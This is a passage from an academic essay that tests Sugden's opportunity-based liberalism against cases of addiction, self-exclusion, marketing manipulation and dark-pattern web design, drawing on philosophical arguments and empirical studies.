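His opportunity criterion doesn't imply this. A guarantee of emergency treatment gives Bert the option to ride without a helmet, crash and survive, which he would otherwise lack. But it takes money, and therefore options, from whoever pays for it. Requiring Bert to insure himself protects other people's money but removes his option of riding uninsured. The criterion can't determine whether Bert should have more options at the taxpayers' expense, just as it couldn't determine how to divide £200 between Louis and Ann.

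The ideal of the responsible agent does not settle the matter either. Bert can say that the ride was his own doing and blame nobody, and the surgeon can still operate. Bert could even agree in advance to pay £50 a year for the right to be treated. This agreement would suit Sugden's approach well, since Bert could ride, the other riders would get the same protection and taxpayers would be no worse off. It also resembles the social insurance that Sugden thinks citizens will typically require before they support a market economy.

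But an approach that depends on agreement can't guarantee that Bert will be saved. If he refuses to pay the £50, careful citizens who never ride may see no advantage to themselves in paying for him, and Sugden explicitly declines to say what they morally owe him. Sugden could appeal to their fear of one day being reckless themselves, but not all of them will have that fear. Scanlon, unlike Sugden, can argue that those without it could not reasonably object to so small a cost when a man's life depends on it.

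This also answers the worry about the motorcyclist who cancelled his insurance the day before he crashed. He owes the cancellation fee because the insurer would not have offered the policy without a term like it, and he could see the fee when he changed his mind. Sugden's account gives no comparable reason why he should lose his life or his savings over the crash. How much he loses depends on how a hospital and its funders decide to treat uninsured patients, which he and his fellow citizens can debate in advance.

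## Addiction as a test case

Bert could have put on his helmet any morning he liked, but many people doubt that someone with an addiction is free in the same way. Holton and Berridge (2014), in *Addiction between compulsion and choice*, repeat William James's story of a drinker who said he could not stop himself from crossing a room to reach a keg of rum, even if a cannon kept firing between him and it. (James may have invented him.) If addiction were always like this, the drinker's choices would hardly be his own, and it would make little sense to defer to them or to hold him responsible for them.

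Most addictions seem less extreme. Suppose Helen drinks a bottle of wine most evenings. Every morning she resolves to stop, and by eight in the evening she has usually opened another bottle, though she has learned nothing new. Described this way, she resembles Jane, who wanted pasta at 10:00 and chicken at 10:30. Whether we should treat her like Jane depends on what happens to her between morning and evening.

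### Four explanations of the same bottle

*A Theory of Rational Addiction* (Becker and Murphy, 1988), the best-known economic account, treats addiction as rational. It assumes that Helen has stable preferences and plans her whole life. Her well-being at any moment depends on how much she drinks, what else she buys, and her stock of past drinking, S. If she drinks c, the stock changes at the rate c − δS, where δ is the rate at which the effects of past drinking fade. A larger stock makes her worse off overall but makes another glass worth more to her. She foresees all this, so the full price of a glass to her is the shop price plus the harm it will do her later.

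Becker and Murphy call a person potentially addicted if drinking more now leads her to drink more in future. In their simplest case, where the interest rate equals the rate σ at which she discounts the future, this happens when

(σ + 2δ)a > b.

Here a is how much a larger stock raises the value of another glass, and b is how quickly the harm from each addition to the stock grows as the stock builds up. With a = 1, b = 1.2 and δ = 0.5, the left side is 1.05 if Helen discounts the future at 5 per cent a year, so she is not potentially addicted. If she discounts it at 50 per cent, the left side rises to 1.5 and she is potentially addicted. Impatience therefore makes people more prone to harmful addictions, but it isn't essential, because a large enough a would have the same effect.

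If past drinking has a strong enough effect, there is a threshold below which Helen's drinking dwindles to nothing and above which it grows. This helps explain why few people smoke only a little, why people often end strong addictions abruptly, and why a divorce or the loss of a job can start an addiction.

On this account, addiction removes none of the three kinds of responsibility. Helen is carrying out her own plan, and nobody has better grounds for interfering with it than with any other plan. But the model doesn't explain why she resolves each morning to abandon her plan. Someone following a consistent plan has no reason to do that, or to pay anyone to keep wine away from her. Evidence that addicts look ahead doesn't settle whether the model is right. In *Is Addiction "Rational"?* (2001), Jonathan Gruber and Botond Köszegi found that smokers respond to announced tax rises before they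 take effect. They pointed out that smokers who plan ahead but give too much weight to the present would do the same.

*Addiction and Cue-Triggered Decision Processes* (Bernheim and Rangel, 2004) assumes that addicts often use drugs by mistake. In the model, Helen has a cold mode, in which she considers all her options and their consequences, and a hot mode, in which she drinks regardless of her underlying preferences. A cue, such as the sight of a wine shop, can put her into the hot mode, and is more likely to do so the more she has drunk in the past. She knows this and takes it into account when she plans.

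Suppose that, by Helen's cold judgement, an evening's drinking makes her worse off by 10, and walking home past the wine shop saves her time worth 3. When she first started drinking, passing the shop led her to drink one time in ten, so the short route had an expected loss of 1 and was worth taking. After some years, it leads her to drink six times in ten, so the expected loss is 6 and she takes the long route. If the shop closed, she could take the short route safely and would be better off by 3. In Becker and Murphy's model, the closure could only make Helen worse off, and under Sugden's Dominance Extension Rule it would also count as a loss or, at best, no change. A tax on wine would help her less than the closure, because a price rise cannot deter someone who buys at any price she can afford.

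As in Bernheim's later work on welfare, only the choices Helen makes without the mistake count as evidence of what is good for her. This excludes her choices in the hot mode, and it is doubtful whether she fully owns them. But she may also decide to drink in the cold mode, at a wedding for instance, and her bank statement won't show which purchases she made in which mode. The model also explains little about how people stop. *Cue-Triggered Addiction and Natural Recovery* extends it with a process in which experience and expected consequences make drug use less rewarding as people get older, and strengthen their control over the urge.

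The philosophers Bennett Foddy and Julian Savulescu argue that a strong desire is all there is to explain in addiction. Foddy and Savulescu (2007), in *Addiction is not an affliction*, describe addiction as a form of pleasure-seeking, driven by a preference much like hunger. People become addicted to sugar, gambling and the internet as well as heroin, and Savulescu (2010), in *The Fiction of Affliction in Addiction*, calls poor self-control and imprudence "features of the human condition". Foddy and Savulescu (2010), in *A Liberal Account of Addiction*, add that we don't know that Helen values anything more than satisfying her desire for wine, or that she lacks autonomy when she drinks. They argue that until someone shows otherwise, we should presume that her choices are as free as anyone else's.

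Helen says that she wants to stop. *Pleasure and Addiction* (2013) reports Foddy and Savulescu's reply that most people think of addicts as helpless, so the worst thing Helen could say is that she drank because she enjoyed it. She therefore has a motive to say that she couldn't help it, and may even come to believe it. This is a serious difficulty for anyone who relies on what people say about their own desires, as Sugden does when he makes an exception for preferences a person disavows. But the reply has limits, because Helen isn't making excuses to anyone if she takes the long way home when nobody is watching.

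A fourth group of writers holds that addiction weakens control without destroying it. Burdman, in *Two problems about moral responsibility in the context of addiction*, points out that people with severe addictions can abstain when they have strong enough reasons, and that few therapists or researchers think otherwise. Yet many drinkers who take medication that makes them violently ill if they drink do so anyway. Abstaining is hard for several reasons. Cravings may persist whatever a person thinks of them, and reminders of the drug capture her attention. Insecure housing, unemployment and companions who drink make stopping harder. Her judgement may also change from hour to hour without any new evidence, as when Helen comes to think by eight o'clock that a drink is a good idea.

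In *Addiction and Agency*, Justin Clarke-Doane and Kathryn Tabb doubt that any of this distinguishes addicts from other people. They compare a cocaine addict who steals a television to buy cocaine with a man who steals one because his own is broken and he likes to watch television over dinner. Most people would partly excuse only the addict. Scientific theories trace addiction to learned "wanting" that exceeds enjoyment, to overvaluing the present, to an identity built around drug use, or to deprived surroundings. Any of these may be true of the second man too. If they excuse the addict, they should also excuse him, and by the same reasoning nobody would be to blame for very much.

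This is a good objection to treating the word "addict" as an excuse in itself. It is weaker against Burdman, who thinks that both control and responsibility come in degrees. On that view, it is no surprise to find the same difficulties in milder forms elsewhere, and the television thief has less of an excuse because his habit was easier to resist.

### Willing and unwilling addicts

Helen's attitude to her drinking might matter as much as its cause. In the 1971 essay that introduced higher-order volitions, Harry Frankfurt imagined two addicts with the same irresistible craving. The unwilling addict hates his addiction and struggles against it, but he always gives in, and he feels the craving as an outside force. The willing addict is delighted with his condition and would try to renew the craving if it faded. Frankfurt thought the willing addict is responsible for taking the drug, even though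 he could not have refrained, because he wants the craving to move him to act.

The willing addict is an easy case for Sugden. This addict identifies with what he does, does not want anyone to limit his options, and needs no theory about his craving to explain why others should leave him alone. Clarke-Doane and Tabb give the novelist William Burroughs as an example of someone who valued his addiction.

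The unwilling addict is a harder case. If he identifies with every dose, as a responsible agent should, he gives up the complaint he most wants to make. If he disavows the craving, Sugden would treat the drug-taking as the act of an alien self. That describes how he feels and gives a reason to help him resist. But he is the only person the dealer can charge for the drugs, and it seems wrong that he could cancel the debt simply by hating the desire that led to it.

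We can avoid this by separating ownership from authority. The unwilling addict took the drug, so the act is his, but his opposition to it weakens any claim that others should respect it as what he wanted. Sugden reasoned similarly about Thaler's guests, who, while eating nuts, wished they could stop.

If Helen still wishes at eight o'clock that she could put the corkscrew down, she is like those guests. But if by then she thinks that she has earned a drink and that her morning resolutions are joyless, she is unwilling in the morning and willing in the evening, and at each time she disapproves of her attitude at the other. Joe has the same problem, except that Helen also has a view about her own desires in each mood. Her evening mood leads her to drink, but that does not show that it is the false one.

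### What people do when the price changes

Laboratory studies have shown that people with addictions can turn drugs down. Carl Hart, a neuroscientist at Columbia University, recruited regular crack users to live in a hospital ward for several weeks. Each morning a nurse gave them a sample of that day's dose without letting them see its size. Several times later in the day, they could choose between the same dose and $5 in cash or as a voucher. As Hart told the *New York Times* in 2013, they usually took the drug when the dose was large but often took the $5 when it was small. When he later raised the offer to $20, every crack and methamphetamine user took the money, although they would not receive it until the study ended.

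These choices are very different from walking in front of a cannon. But the subjects were living on a ward, away from the places where they usually used drugs, and none of them had to give up cocaine for good. Someone can turn down a single dose on a ward and still be unable to stay off the drug at home.

Contingency management comes closer to ordinary life. Patients live at home and earn rewards for testing negative for drugs. In a 1994 trial by Stephen Higgins and colleagues, 40 people dependent on cocaine had 24 weeks of treatment, and half of them could also earn vouchers during the first 12. Three quarters of the voucher group completed the treatment, compared with 40 per cent of the others. The voucher group's longest unbroken period without cocaine averaged 11.7 weeks, compared with 6 for the others.

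The benefits shrink when the rewards end, but don't seem to vanish. Meredith Ginley and colleagues pooled 23 trials in 2021 and found that people offered rewards still had about 22 per cent higher odds of abstinence, typically some six months after the incentives stopped. The evidence is stronger for smoking. The 2025 update of the Cochrane review *Incentives for smoking cessation* found that people offered incentives were about one and a half times as likely to have quit at follow-ups of six months or more. Lara Coughlin and colleagues, writing in the *American Journal of Psychiatry* that year, compared 1,481 US veterans who had received contingency management for stimulant use with 1,481 similar veterans who had not. The treated veterans were 41 per cent less likely to die within a year. The study did not assign treatment at random, so some of the gap may reflect which patients the clinics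 chose or which ones agreed to come.

Supporters of the liberal account also point to the many people who stop on their own. Holton and Berridge note that most addicts recover by their mid-thirties, and *Pleasure and Addiction* lists pregnancy among the ordinary reasons Foddy and Savulescu give for stopping. In a large American household survey, Catalina Lopez-Quintero and colleagues (2011) estimated that half of those who become dependent on cocaine are in remission about 5 years later. The figure was 14 years for alcohol and 26 for nicotine. John Kelly and colleagues (2017) found that 46 per cent of Americans who had resolved a drug or alcohol problem had done so without treatment or a support group. Household surveys miss people who are dead, homeless or in prison, so these estimates probably overstate recovery in the worst cases.

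Together, these findings are strong evidence against literal compulsion, but weaker evidence that people could have stopped whenever they liked. A drinker who quits in her fourteenth year of drinking has shown that she could quit then, when she may have had a new job and a child, but not that she could have quit in her third. Similarly, an offer of cash gives a person something definite to think about at the moment of choice, whereas better health in ten years does not, so the payment may create some of the control that people show when they are paid.

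Contingency management also appeals to Sugden because, however addiction works, the scheme enlarges the patient's opportunity set from her point of view. She gains the option of earning vouchers, which she may refuse, and nobody has to decide whether her cravings are really hers.

### Responsibility without blame

The philosopher Hanna Pickard worked for years in a therapeutic community for people with personality disorders. In *Responsibility without Blame for Addiction* (2017), she argues that people with addictions are responsible for using drugs because they have choice and at least some control, but she denies that we may therefore blame them when they fail to use that control. Treatment depends on their using it, so telling Helen she is helpless to control her drinking could harm her. But hostile blame, by which Pickard means anger or contempt that people feel entitled to, tends to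 make people hopeless and drive them away. A clinician can ask Helen why she missed an appointment, and expect an answer, without that hostility.

Pickard's 2026 book, *What Would You Do Alone in a Cage with Nothing but Cocaine?*, takes its title from experiments on isolated animals with little to do except take drugs. She argues that no single explanation fits every addiction. Some people use drugs to escape misery, some to belong somewhere, some because they have come to see themselves as addicts, and some to hurt themselves. It is therefore more useful to ask Helen what the wine does for her than to ask whether her brain is diseased.

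This keeps ownership intact, but it doesn't by itself reduce Helen's liability. A clinic can speak to her kindly and still charge her for the missed appointment. We need a further reason to reduce her liability, and Pickard's attention to circumstances suggests one. On Scanlon's view, a chance to avoid harm does less to justify leaving someone with the results if it was a poor chance. If Helen drinks because she is lonely and in pain and has little else to turn to, she had a worse opportunity to avoid liver disease than someone with a comfortable life. Other people then have more reason to help bear the consequences, even though her drinking was her own doing.

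Blaming an addicted person fairly requires judging how much control they had, a judgment that a public rule can avoid. In Burdman's main example, Diego invites his new partner, Juan, to dinner with his parents, and Juan arrives drunk. If Juan has a severe addiction, he may deserve less blame, but how much less depends on how much he could control himself that afternoon. Diego has no good way to find out. He risks being unfair to Juan by blaming him too much or condescending by blaming him too little. A health service can decide in advance to treat liver disease whatever caused it, so no doctor has to guess how hard Helen tried.

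### "Not the same person anymore"

Families often say that an addiction has turned someone they love into a different person. If this were literally true, it would give some support to Sugden's talk of alien selves, and perhaps to people who want to disown what they did while addicted.

Earp, Skorburg and colleagues (2019), in *Addiction, Identity, Morality*, examined how much people think addiction changes who someone is, in six studies with a total of 3,620 American participants. In the first, participants read about Jim, a 27-year-old who had either become addicted to drugs or recovered from an addiction in the past year. They then rated how much he had changed as a person, from 0 (not at all) to 100 (completely). The average was 74.4 when he had become addicted and 65.1 when he had recovered, so participants saw a large change in both cases. The difference between the two disappeared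 in the second study (66.7 against 66.4). In a larger repeat of the first study, the averages were 70.9 and 67.4, a difference that could have been due to chance (p = 0.096).

The later studies described changes in the person's character. The fourth, which Earp and colleagues preregistered, used stories about five people whose character improved or worsened when they started or stopped taking a drug.

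| What the person did | Effect on character | Average rating of change |
|---|---|---|
| Started a recreational drug | Worse | 77.4 |
| Stopped a recreational drug | Better | 68.1 |
| Started a medicine | Better | 64.2 |
| Stopped a medicine | Worse | 72.7 |

Participants saw more change when the person became worse, whether a drug or the lack of it caused the change. Earp and colleagues explain this by a common assumption that people are good deep down, and that someone who behaves badly has therefore moved away from their true self.

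Their last study also tested Frankfurt's idea. Jim took a medicine that made him a better or worse person, and he had either wanted that change or not. Participants thought he had changed slightly less if he had wanted it (75.8 against 79.7). When they rated how far he was from his true self, whether he had wanted the change mattered less than whether it made him better or worse. The averages were 59.2 if he had wanted the change and 73.5 if he had not, compared with 55.2 if he became better and 81.3 if he became worse.

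None of this suggests that participants thought a different man had replaced Jim. One question asked whether "Jim is now pretty different from what he used to be all about", which makes sense only if he is still Jim, and Earp and colleagues say they meant this looser kind of identity. Helen therefore can't use such judgements to disown her bar bill, and they are also a poor basis for overriding her. A relative who says that the drinking "isn't really her" may mean little more than that he liked her better sober, much as we side with Parfit's young Russian because we prefer his ideals.

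### Asking other people to say no

Helen's requests on her own behalf are better evidence. When Sugden made his concession to Schubert, his example was someone like Helen, who wants protection from passing impulses to consume harmful and addictive products. He thinks such cases are exceptional.

A trial by Scott Halpern and colleagues, published in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 2015, suggests how exceptional they are. It offered some smokers about $800 for quitting. Others could get the same money only if they first deposited $150 of their own, which they would lose if they failed. Of those offered the plain reward, 90 per cent accepted, compared with 14 per cent of those asked for a deposit. After six months, 15.7 per cent of everyone offered the reward had quit, against 10.2 per cent of those offered the deposit scheme and 6 per cent of those who got the usual help. But Halpern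 and colleagues estimated that, among smokers who would have accepted either scheme, the deposit was considerably more effective.

Sugden could fairly say that most smokers did not want to restrict their own future choices. But some may have refused because they expected to fail and lose the money. A smoker who distrusts her future self has reason to want a constraint but also to fear a penalty, so low take-up doesn't show that self-control problems are rare.

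People seem keener on milder limits. In *Digital Addiction* (2022), Hunt Allcott, Matthew Gentzkow and Lena Song studied about 2,000 American smartphone users. They paid some of these users $2.50 for each hour they cut from their time on social media and similar apps over three weeks. Use fell by 56 minutes a day and was still 19 minutes a day lower in the three weeks after the payments ended, which suggests that past use feeds present use, as Becker and Murphy supposed. Others were given an app that let them set their own daily limits, starting the next day, but were not paid to cut down. They used their phones for 22 minutes a day less over 12 weeks. A person with Becker and Murphy's stable preferences would have had no use for those limits. Allcott, Gentzkow and Song estimate that self-control problems account for 31 per cent of social media use, though that figure depends on their model.

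Sugden could welcome the app, since it needs no law and a user who tires of a limit can change it for the following day. Gambling self-exclusion is a more serious test. In Britain, a gambler can register with a scheme called GAMSTOP for six months, a year or five years, and every licensed online gambling company must then refuse her bets. She can't cancel early. If she changes her mind in the second month, the law still enforces her earlier choice and prevents a transaction that she and the company both want.

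The evidence for self-exclusion is encouraging but weak. In *One Decade of Self-Exclusion* (2010), Sarah Nelson and colleagues interviewed 113 people who had banned themselves for life from Missouri's casinos between four and ten years earlier. Most were gambling less and had fewer problems. But half of those who tried to enter a Missouri casino after signing up succeeded, and the researchers concluded that signing up had probably helped more than enforcement. In Sweden, which has a national register, Anders Håkansson and Carolina Widinghoff (2020) surveyed online gamblers and found that nearly four in ten of those who had excluded themselves had gambled anyway. Sugden would expect this of a market that sells people ways around their own constraints. People also tend to sign up when their gambling is at its worst, so many would have improved without the scheme, and neither study had a randomly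 chosen comparison group to show how many.

If self-exclusion helps mainly through the act of signing up, it may be closer to self-command than it looks. A gambler who has made her resolution official may find it easier to keep, even if casino staff never recognise her. But some people also want to be turned away at the door, and Sugden's criterion gives that wish no weight. The obvious amendment is to let a person have her options limited for a fixed period at her own request, without limiting anyone else's. She can then reconsider when the period ends. Missouri's lifetime ban, which let a person at 30 decide for herself at 70, is much harder to justify.

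Self-exclusion also changes who should bear a loss. Suppose a woman asks a casino to turn her away and it agrees, but it later lets her in and she loses £5,000. She is responsible for the bets because she placed them. But she had asked the casino not to take them, and it profited from breaking its word, so it seems fair that it should give the money back.

### Changed her mind or lost control

It would be easier to decide whether to hold Helen to her morning request if we knew what happens to her by the evening. We can't tell from how much she drinks, since she might drink the same bottle in either case, but other evidence could help.

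| Evidence | If her preference changes | If her control is impaired |
|---|---|---|
| What she says privately while drinking | She wants this drink | She wishes she could stop |
| Her forecast of how much she will drink this week | Wrong about as often in either direction | Usually too low |
| The effect of seeing a wine shop | She drinks more and also values the drink more | She drinks more without valuing it more |
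| A limit that she can renew each month | She lets it lapse | She keeps renewing it |

No single row is decisive. Helen may say what she thinks a researcher wants to hear, and someone who isn't very self-aware will also make bad forecasts. Allcott, Gentzkow and Song found that people were partly unaware of their self-control problems, which fits the right-hand column better. *A Foundation for Cue-Triggered Behavior* models sudden changes of preference after cues, and shows that economists can test the model by combining people's choices with other data about them. This is the right approach, because choices alone fit both explanations equally well.

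New drugs may provide another test. In a small trial that Christian Hendershot and colleagues published in 2025, 48 adults with alcohol use disorder who were not seeking treatment received weekly injections of either semaglutide, a diabetes and weight-loss drug, or a placebo. Those on semaglutide reported less craving and drank less on the days they drank, but they did not drink on fewer days. The drug might have weakened an overpowering urge or made an ordinary pleasure less enjoyable. Researchers could learn more by asking participants, once they know what the drug does, whether they want to keep taking it. A willing drinker would probably stop so that she could enjoy drinking again, while an unwilling one would want to continue.

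If Burdman is right that judgement can shift without new evidence, some people will fit neither column. At eight o'clock Helen would sincerely think the wine worth having, and value it more because she had passed the shop, yet she would underestimate her drinking every week and keep renewing her limit every month. Better measurement wouldn't show which of her judgements is the real one. But other people can respect a limit she has repeatedly asked for, and could have let lapse each time, without answering that question.

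## Preferences produced by manipulation

The wine shop on Helen's way home may have arranged its window to tempt people like her. Sellers try to influence almost everyone's purchases, not just those of people with addictions. In a mild example from Sugden, he buys a can of sweet drink that he would have walked past on a lower shelf. The marketing experts in his story know that shelf height affects people like him, but he doesn't.

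Sugden still counts the purchase as his own choice. He wanted the drink when he bought it, and he thinks ordinary psychology governs all his choices, including the ones nobody tried to influence.

It is also hard to say what an uninfluenced choice would be. In *Disengaging liberalism from rationality*, Sugden describes a classroom experiment in which Jack Knetsch gave some people a coffee mug and offered to swap it for a chocolate bar, and 89 per cent kept the mug. He gave others the chocolate and offered the reverse swap, and 90 per cent kept the chocolate. Nobody was trying to sell them anything, but what they had received a few minutes earlier largely settled what they preferred. A shop can't avoid such effects either, because wherever it puts the drinks, their placement influences what people choose.

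### Wants that a seller sets out to create

Layout can shape preferences by accident, but many sellers set out to create a want. Thaler and Sunstein describe a Cinnabon bakery at Chicago's O'Hare Airport whose smell diverts travellers on their way to buy fruit and yoghurt. In *Phishing for Phools* (2015), the economists George Akerlof and Robert Shiller use Cinnabon as their favourite example of "phishing", which means getting people to do things that serve the phisher's interests and not their own.

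Sugden pictures himself as the customer. His connecting flight is late, and he is tired and bored. He doesn't normally buy snacks when he travels, but he suddenly wants something sweet, notices the bakery and buys a bun. The delay and the smell both helped cause his desire. The delay was bad luck, whereas the company may have intended the smell to reach him.

Sugden denies that this intention gives him less reason to value the offer. Entrepreneurs make money by working out what people will want, and where and when, and then drawing their attention to it. Preachers, politicians and scientists also persuade people partly through psychological cues. Sugden defends such persuasion only when it isn't deceptive.

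Akerlof and Shiller think some purchases are so harmful that nobody could want them, and they point out that no one wants to be an alcoholic. Sugden agrees that no one wants that, but replies that people decide to have another drink, which they can certainly want, rather than to become alcoholics.

Sugden is right that a seller's wish for profit doesn't by itself make a want any less the buyer's own. But even though every choice has psychological causes, it doesn't follow that a choice is the chooser's own whatever caused it. Otherwise, a choice produced by controlling someone's brain would be that person's own. Sugden limits his claim to *ordinary* psychology, which excludes brain control but still covers almost everything a skilled marketer does.

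### How much a preference's history matters

In *Living Without Free Will* (2001), the philosopher Derk Pereboom asks whether there is any such limit. He describes four cases in which Professor Plum murders a woman called White for selfish reasons. In each, Plum approves of the desire he acts on, acts in character, and would have held back if his reasons had been different enough.

1. Neuroscientists control Plum's brain directly and produce each step of his reasoning.
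2. They programmed him at the start of his life to reason selfishly, and have left him alone since.
3. His household and community trained him to be selfish when he was too young to resist.
4. He grew up normally, in a world where earlier events and the laws of nature determine everything people do.

Pereboom thinks Plum doesn't deserve blame in the first case. He finds no difference between one case and the next that could make Plum responsible, so he concludes that Plum doesn't deserve blame in the fourth case either. Sugden reasons in the opposite direction, starting with ordinary choices, which he assumes are people's own, and extending the same treatment to the man in front of the drinks. Michael McKenna answers Pereboom similarly, arguing that if an ordinary Plum can be responsible, the controlled one might be too.

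Pereboom's argument therefore gives no reason to treat the chilled drink differently from any other purchase. It also doesn't entitle Sugden to a refund, because it is about whether people deserve blame, and Pereboom accepts other grounds for holding them responsible for what they do, such as protecting others or improving their future conduct.

Alfred Mele distinguishes values a person has developed from values implanted by manipulation in *Autonomous Agents* (1995). He imagines Beth, a talented but easygoing philosopher whose dean wants her to publish more. Without her knowledge, the dean has a team of brainwashers give her the values of her most driven colleague overnight. Beth wakes up wanting to work all day, thinks about it, and approves. She would now pass Frankfurt's test as easily as her colleague does. Mele still thinks that only the colleague is autonomous in holding these values,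 because she developed them over years and could have questioned or resisted them. The brainwashers bypassed Beth's ability to do that, and she can't easily get rid of her new values.

Nothing like this happened to Sugden at the shelf. He knew that he was thirsty and that he disliked sweetness, he hesitated between the two, and he would have stopped wanting the drink once he had drunk something else. On Mele's account, the purchase seems clearly his own.

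In "Autonomy and Personal History" (1991), John Christman argues that whether a desire is a person's own depends on her attitude to how it developed. Roughly, the desire is hers if she didn't resist that process, or wouldn't have resisted if she had paid attention to it. She must also be able to reflect on the process reasonably and without deceiving herself. Without this condition, someone brainwashed into approving of her own brainwashing would count as autonomous.

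Sugden passes this test, since he imagines learning about the shelf and doesn't mind. Another customer might be furious. The same shelf would then produce an autonomous desire in one person but not in the other. This partly suits Sugden's approach, because it lets the people concerned judge, rather than an official. But the furious customer may object to how the shop influenced her and still want the drink, so it would be a mistake to cancel her purchase because she is angry.

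In *Sour Grapes* (1983), Jon Elster discusses preferences that may form without a manipulator, like that of the fox who decides that the grapes he can't reach are sour. Elster calls a preference adaptive when a process the person isn't aware of adjusts it to what she can get. He distinguishes this from learning and from deliberately training oneself to be content with what one has. For example, a villager who can't move to the city may stop wanting to. If she wants to again as soon as she can go, she had probably only adapted. Elster also observes that necessity can't have shaped a person's wish to do something if she is free both to do it and not to do it.

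Sugden was free to leave the can in the cabinet, so Elster has no reason to suspect his preference. But the shop sold no chilled drinks without sugar. If Sugden had slowly come to like sweet drinks because shops offered nothing else, his taste would look much more like the fox's. Sugden's criterion handles such cases well because it counts the options people have, regardless of how satisfied they are, so the fox's inability to reach the grapes still matters after he stops wanting them.

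### Four kinds of influence

False information, hidden prices, pressure and the shaping of taste affect a person's opportunities in different ways, but critics of marketing often discuss them together, as if the same objection applied to all of them.

| Influence | Example | Effect on opportunity |
|---|---|---|
| False information | A seller describes a used phone as new | The buyer can't get what she chose |
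| Concealment of options or prices | A ticket office doesn't mention a cheaper ticket | The buyer can't choose what she doesn't know about |
| Pressure that bypasses attention | A bakery lets its smell reach travellers, or a website ticks a box in advance | None if the buyer can easily refuse, but a loss if she doesn't notice that there is a choice |
| Gradual shaping of taste | Years of advertising make sweet drinks seem normal | Usually none |

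In *Transactional fairness in consumer markets*, Lyons and Sugden explain what sellers owe their customers in the first two cases. A firm must let customers with normal expectations understand what they are agreeing to, and must not hinder them from leaving or buying elsewhere. It also must not knowingly exploit people whose ability to understand the deal, or to search for a better one, is visibly impaired. "Normal expectations" vary between markets. For example, shoppers know to be more careful at a flea market than in a department store.

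Suppose a passenger pays £40 for an anytime ticket when the same office would have sold her an off-peak ticket for £25. She has lost £15 that she could have spent on anything she liked. If we assume only that she would rather pay less for the same journey, we can see that the company treated her unfairly without asking whether she was right to travel.

Lyons and Sugden imagine Arthur, an 85-year-old with a good pension and a failing memory, who keeps incurring bank charges. Competition makes banks pass the profit on as cheaper accounts, which benefit Bella, a single mother on a low income. An economist who wanted to raise total welfare might approve of the result. Lyons and Sugden object to how the bank treats Arthur, regardless of who gains overall. They rely on the requirement that he deal with the bank voluntarily, because Sugden's opportunity criterion alone couldn't weigh Arthur's loss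 against Bella's gain.

The same principle covers obstacles to leaving. A firm that lets people subscribe online but makes them telephone to cancel makes one of their options harder to reach. Lyons and Sugden suggest the benchmark that leaving a contract should be as easy as entering it. They also object to offers that expire before a buyer could reasonably compare them with others. Citizens who would rather not read every contract can still support rules like these. Sugden thinks most consumers would admit that they skip the small print when they renew their insurance, and so could reasonably approve of a regulator who makes firms display the most important clauses.

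Pressure is harder to judge when nothing is concealed. Adam Oliver would still regulate firms that use psychological cues to sell people more than they would otherwise want. Lyons and Sugden reply that his proposal would count against any advertisement that links a product with a pleasant scene, and they doubt that anyone can say how much a customer would "otherwise" want. British car buyers, for example, often take out insurance that covers the gap between a car's value and what they owe on it. Over 90 per cent of sales happen when people buy the car, although the same cover usually costs less when bought separately. The excitement of the showroom may lead people to buy insurance they don't want, or boredom with financial matters may later stop them from buying insurance they do want.

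That reply is fair for the showroom, but it doesn't extend to a box a website ticks in advance. Sugden knew he was buying a drink. Someone who never notices the box has no desire for the extra product, not even an arbitrary one, so charging her for it doesn't give her anything she wanted at the time. Sugden can therefore object to the box for the same reason he defends the shelf, which is that people should be able to get what they want when they choose.

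Sugden's principles mostly don't cover the gradual shaping of taste. A person who has grown up with advertisements for sweet drinks can buy water as easily as anyone else, and her liking for sugar is real. *The limits of opportunity-only* (2021) objects that Sugden's criterion largely neglects how people come to have their preferences. The objection is fair, but fully fixing the problem would require someone to decide which tastes people should have developed. Lyons and Sugden's rule about impaired understanding offers young children some protection from advertisers who target them, without anyone having to judge the children's tastes.

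### Experiments on online design

Dark patterns are web and app designs that steer people into choices by confusing or pressuring them. Jamie Luguri and Lior Strahilevitz tested such designs in *Shining a Light on Dark Patterns* (2021). In their first experiment, nearly 2,000 American adults answered questions about privacy and then read that they would be enrolled in a data protection plan that would be free at first and then charge a monthly fee. The plan did not exist, and nobody paid anything.

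One group could simply accept or decline. A second group faced milder manipulation than the third. The page recommended accepting, and to decline, people had to click "other options" and then say that they did not want to protect their data. The third group also had to wait through several screens about identity theft and answer a confusingly worded question before they could decline.

| Design | Accepted the plan |
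|---|---|
| Simple choice | 11.3% |
| Mild manipulation | 25.8% |
| Aggressive manipulation | 41.9% |

The aggressive design made people angry, but the mild one did not, even though it more than doubled acceptance. Less educated participants were especially susceptible to the mild design.

A second experiment, with nearly 4,000 people, compared particular techniques. About 15 per cent accepted after an ordinary message, and about 30 per cent accepted when the page printed the important terms less prominently. Trick questions and obstacles to refusing were also very effective. Saying that other people had signed up, or making refusal sound foolish, had smaller effects, and telling people to act at once made almost no difference.

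These results suggest that Sugden can already oppose most of the strongest techniques, because they work by hiding something or getting in the way. *Designing Consent* (2025), a field experiment on cookie banners by Chiara Farronato, Andrey Fradkin and Tesary Lin, gives similar evidence. Placing some options behind an extra click strongly affected what people chose, but shading one button to make it stand out did not.

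Luguri and Strahilevitz also found that the price of the plan hardly affected how many people accepted it when they used manipulative designs. If the designs had made people want the plan, a higher price should have put more of them off. It seems more likely that many participants accepted the plan without much wanting it. Another possible explanation is that people expected to cancel before the free period ended.

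Many customers do not cancel subscriptions in time. *Selling Subscriptions* (2025), by Liran Einav, Benjamin Klopack and Neale Mahoney, found that cancellations rose sharply when banks replaced subscribers' payment cards and subscribers had to enter new details to keep their subscriptions. It estimates that customers' inattention increased sellers' revenue by between 14 per cent and more than 200 per cent, depending on the service. *Dark patterns and consumer vulnerability* (2025), by Amit Zac and colleagues, reports that manipulative designs worked across different groups of consumers, not only on those whom regulators usually class as vulnerable.

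### Charging the manipulator

A manipulated choice can still be the person's own even when the manipulator bears the resulting loss. English contract law works roughly this way. If a seller's false statement leads someone to buy a used phone as new, the contract is not automatically void, but she can usually cancel it and get her money back, or keep the phone if she likes it. The law leaves that decision to her, and the seller can't hold her to the purchase merely because she agreed to it. This fits Scanlon's view that leaving someone with a loss is harder to justify when she had a poor chance to avoid it.

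Deciding who should get a refund is harder when a firm has manipulated thousands of people. If 11.3 per cent of customers would have accepted a plan anyway and 41.9 per cent accept under an aggressive design, the design accounts for nearly three quarters of the sales, assuming it put off nobody who wanted the plan. But the firm can't tell from its records which customers accepted because of the design. Refunding everyone would give some people money back for a service they wanted, but that seems better than refunding no one, since the firm created the uncertainty and profited from it.

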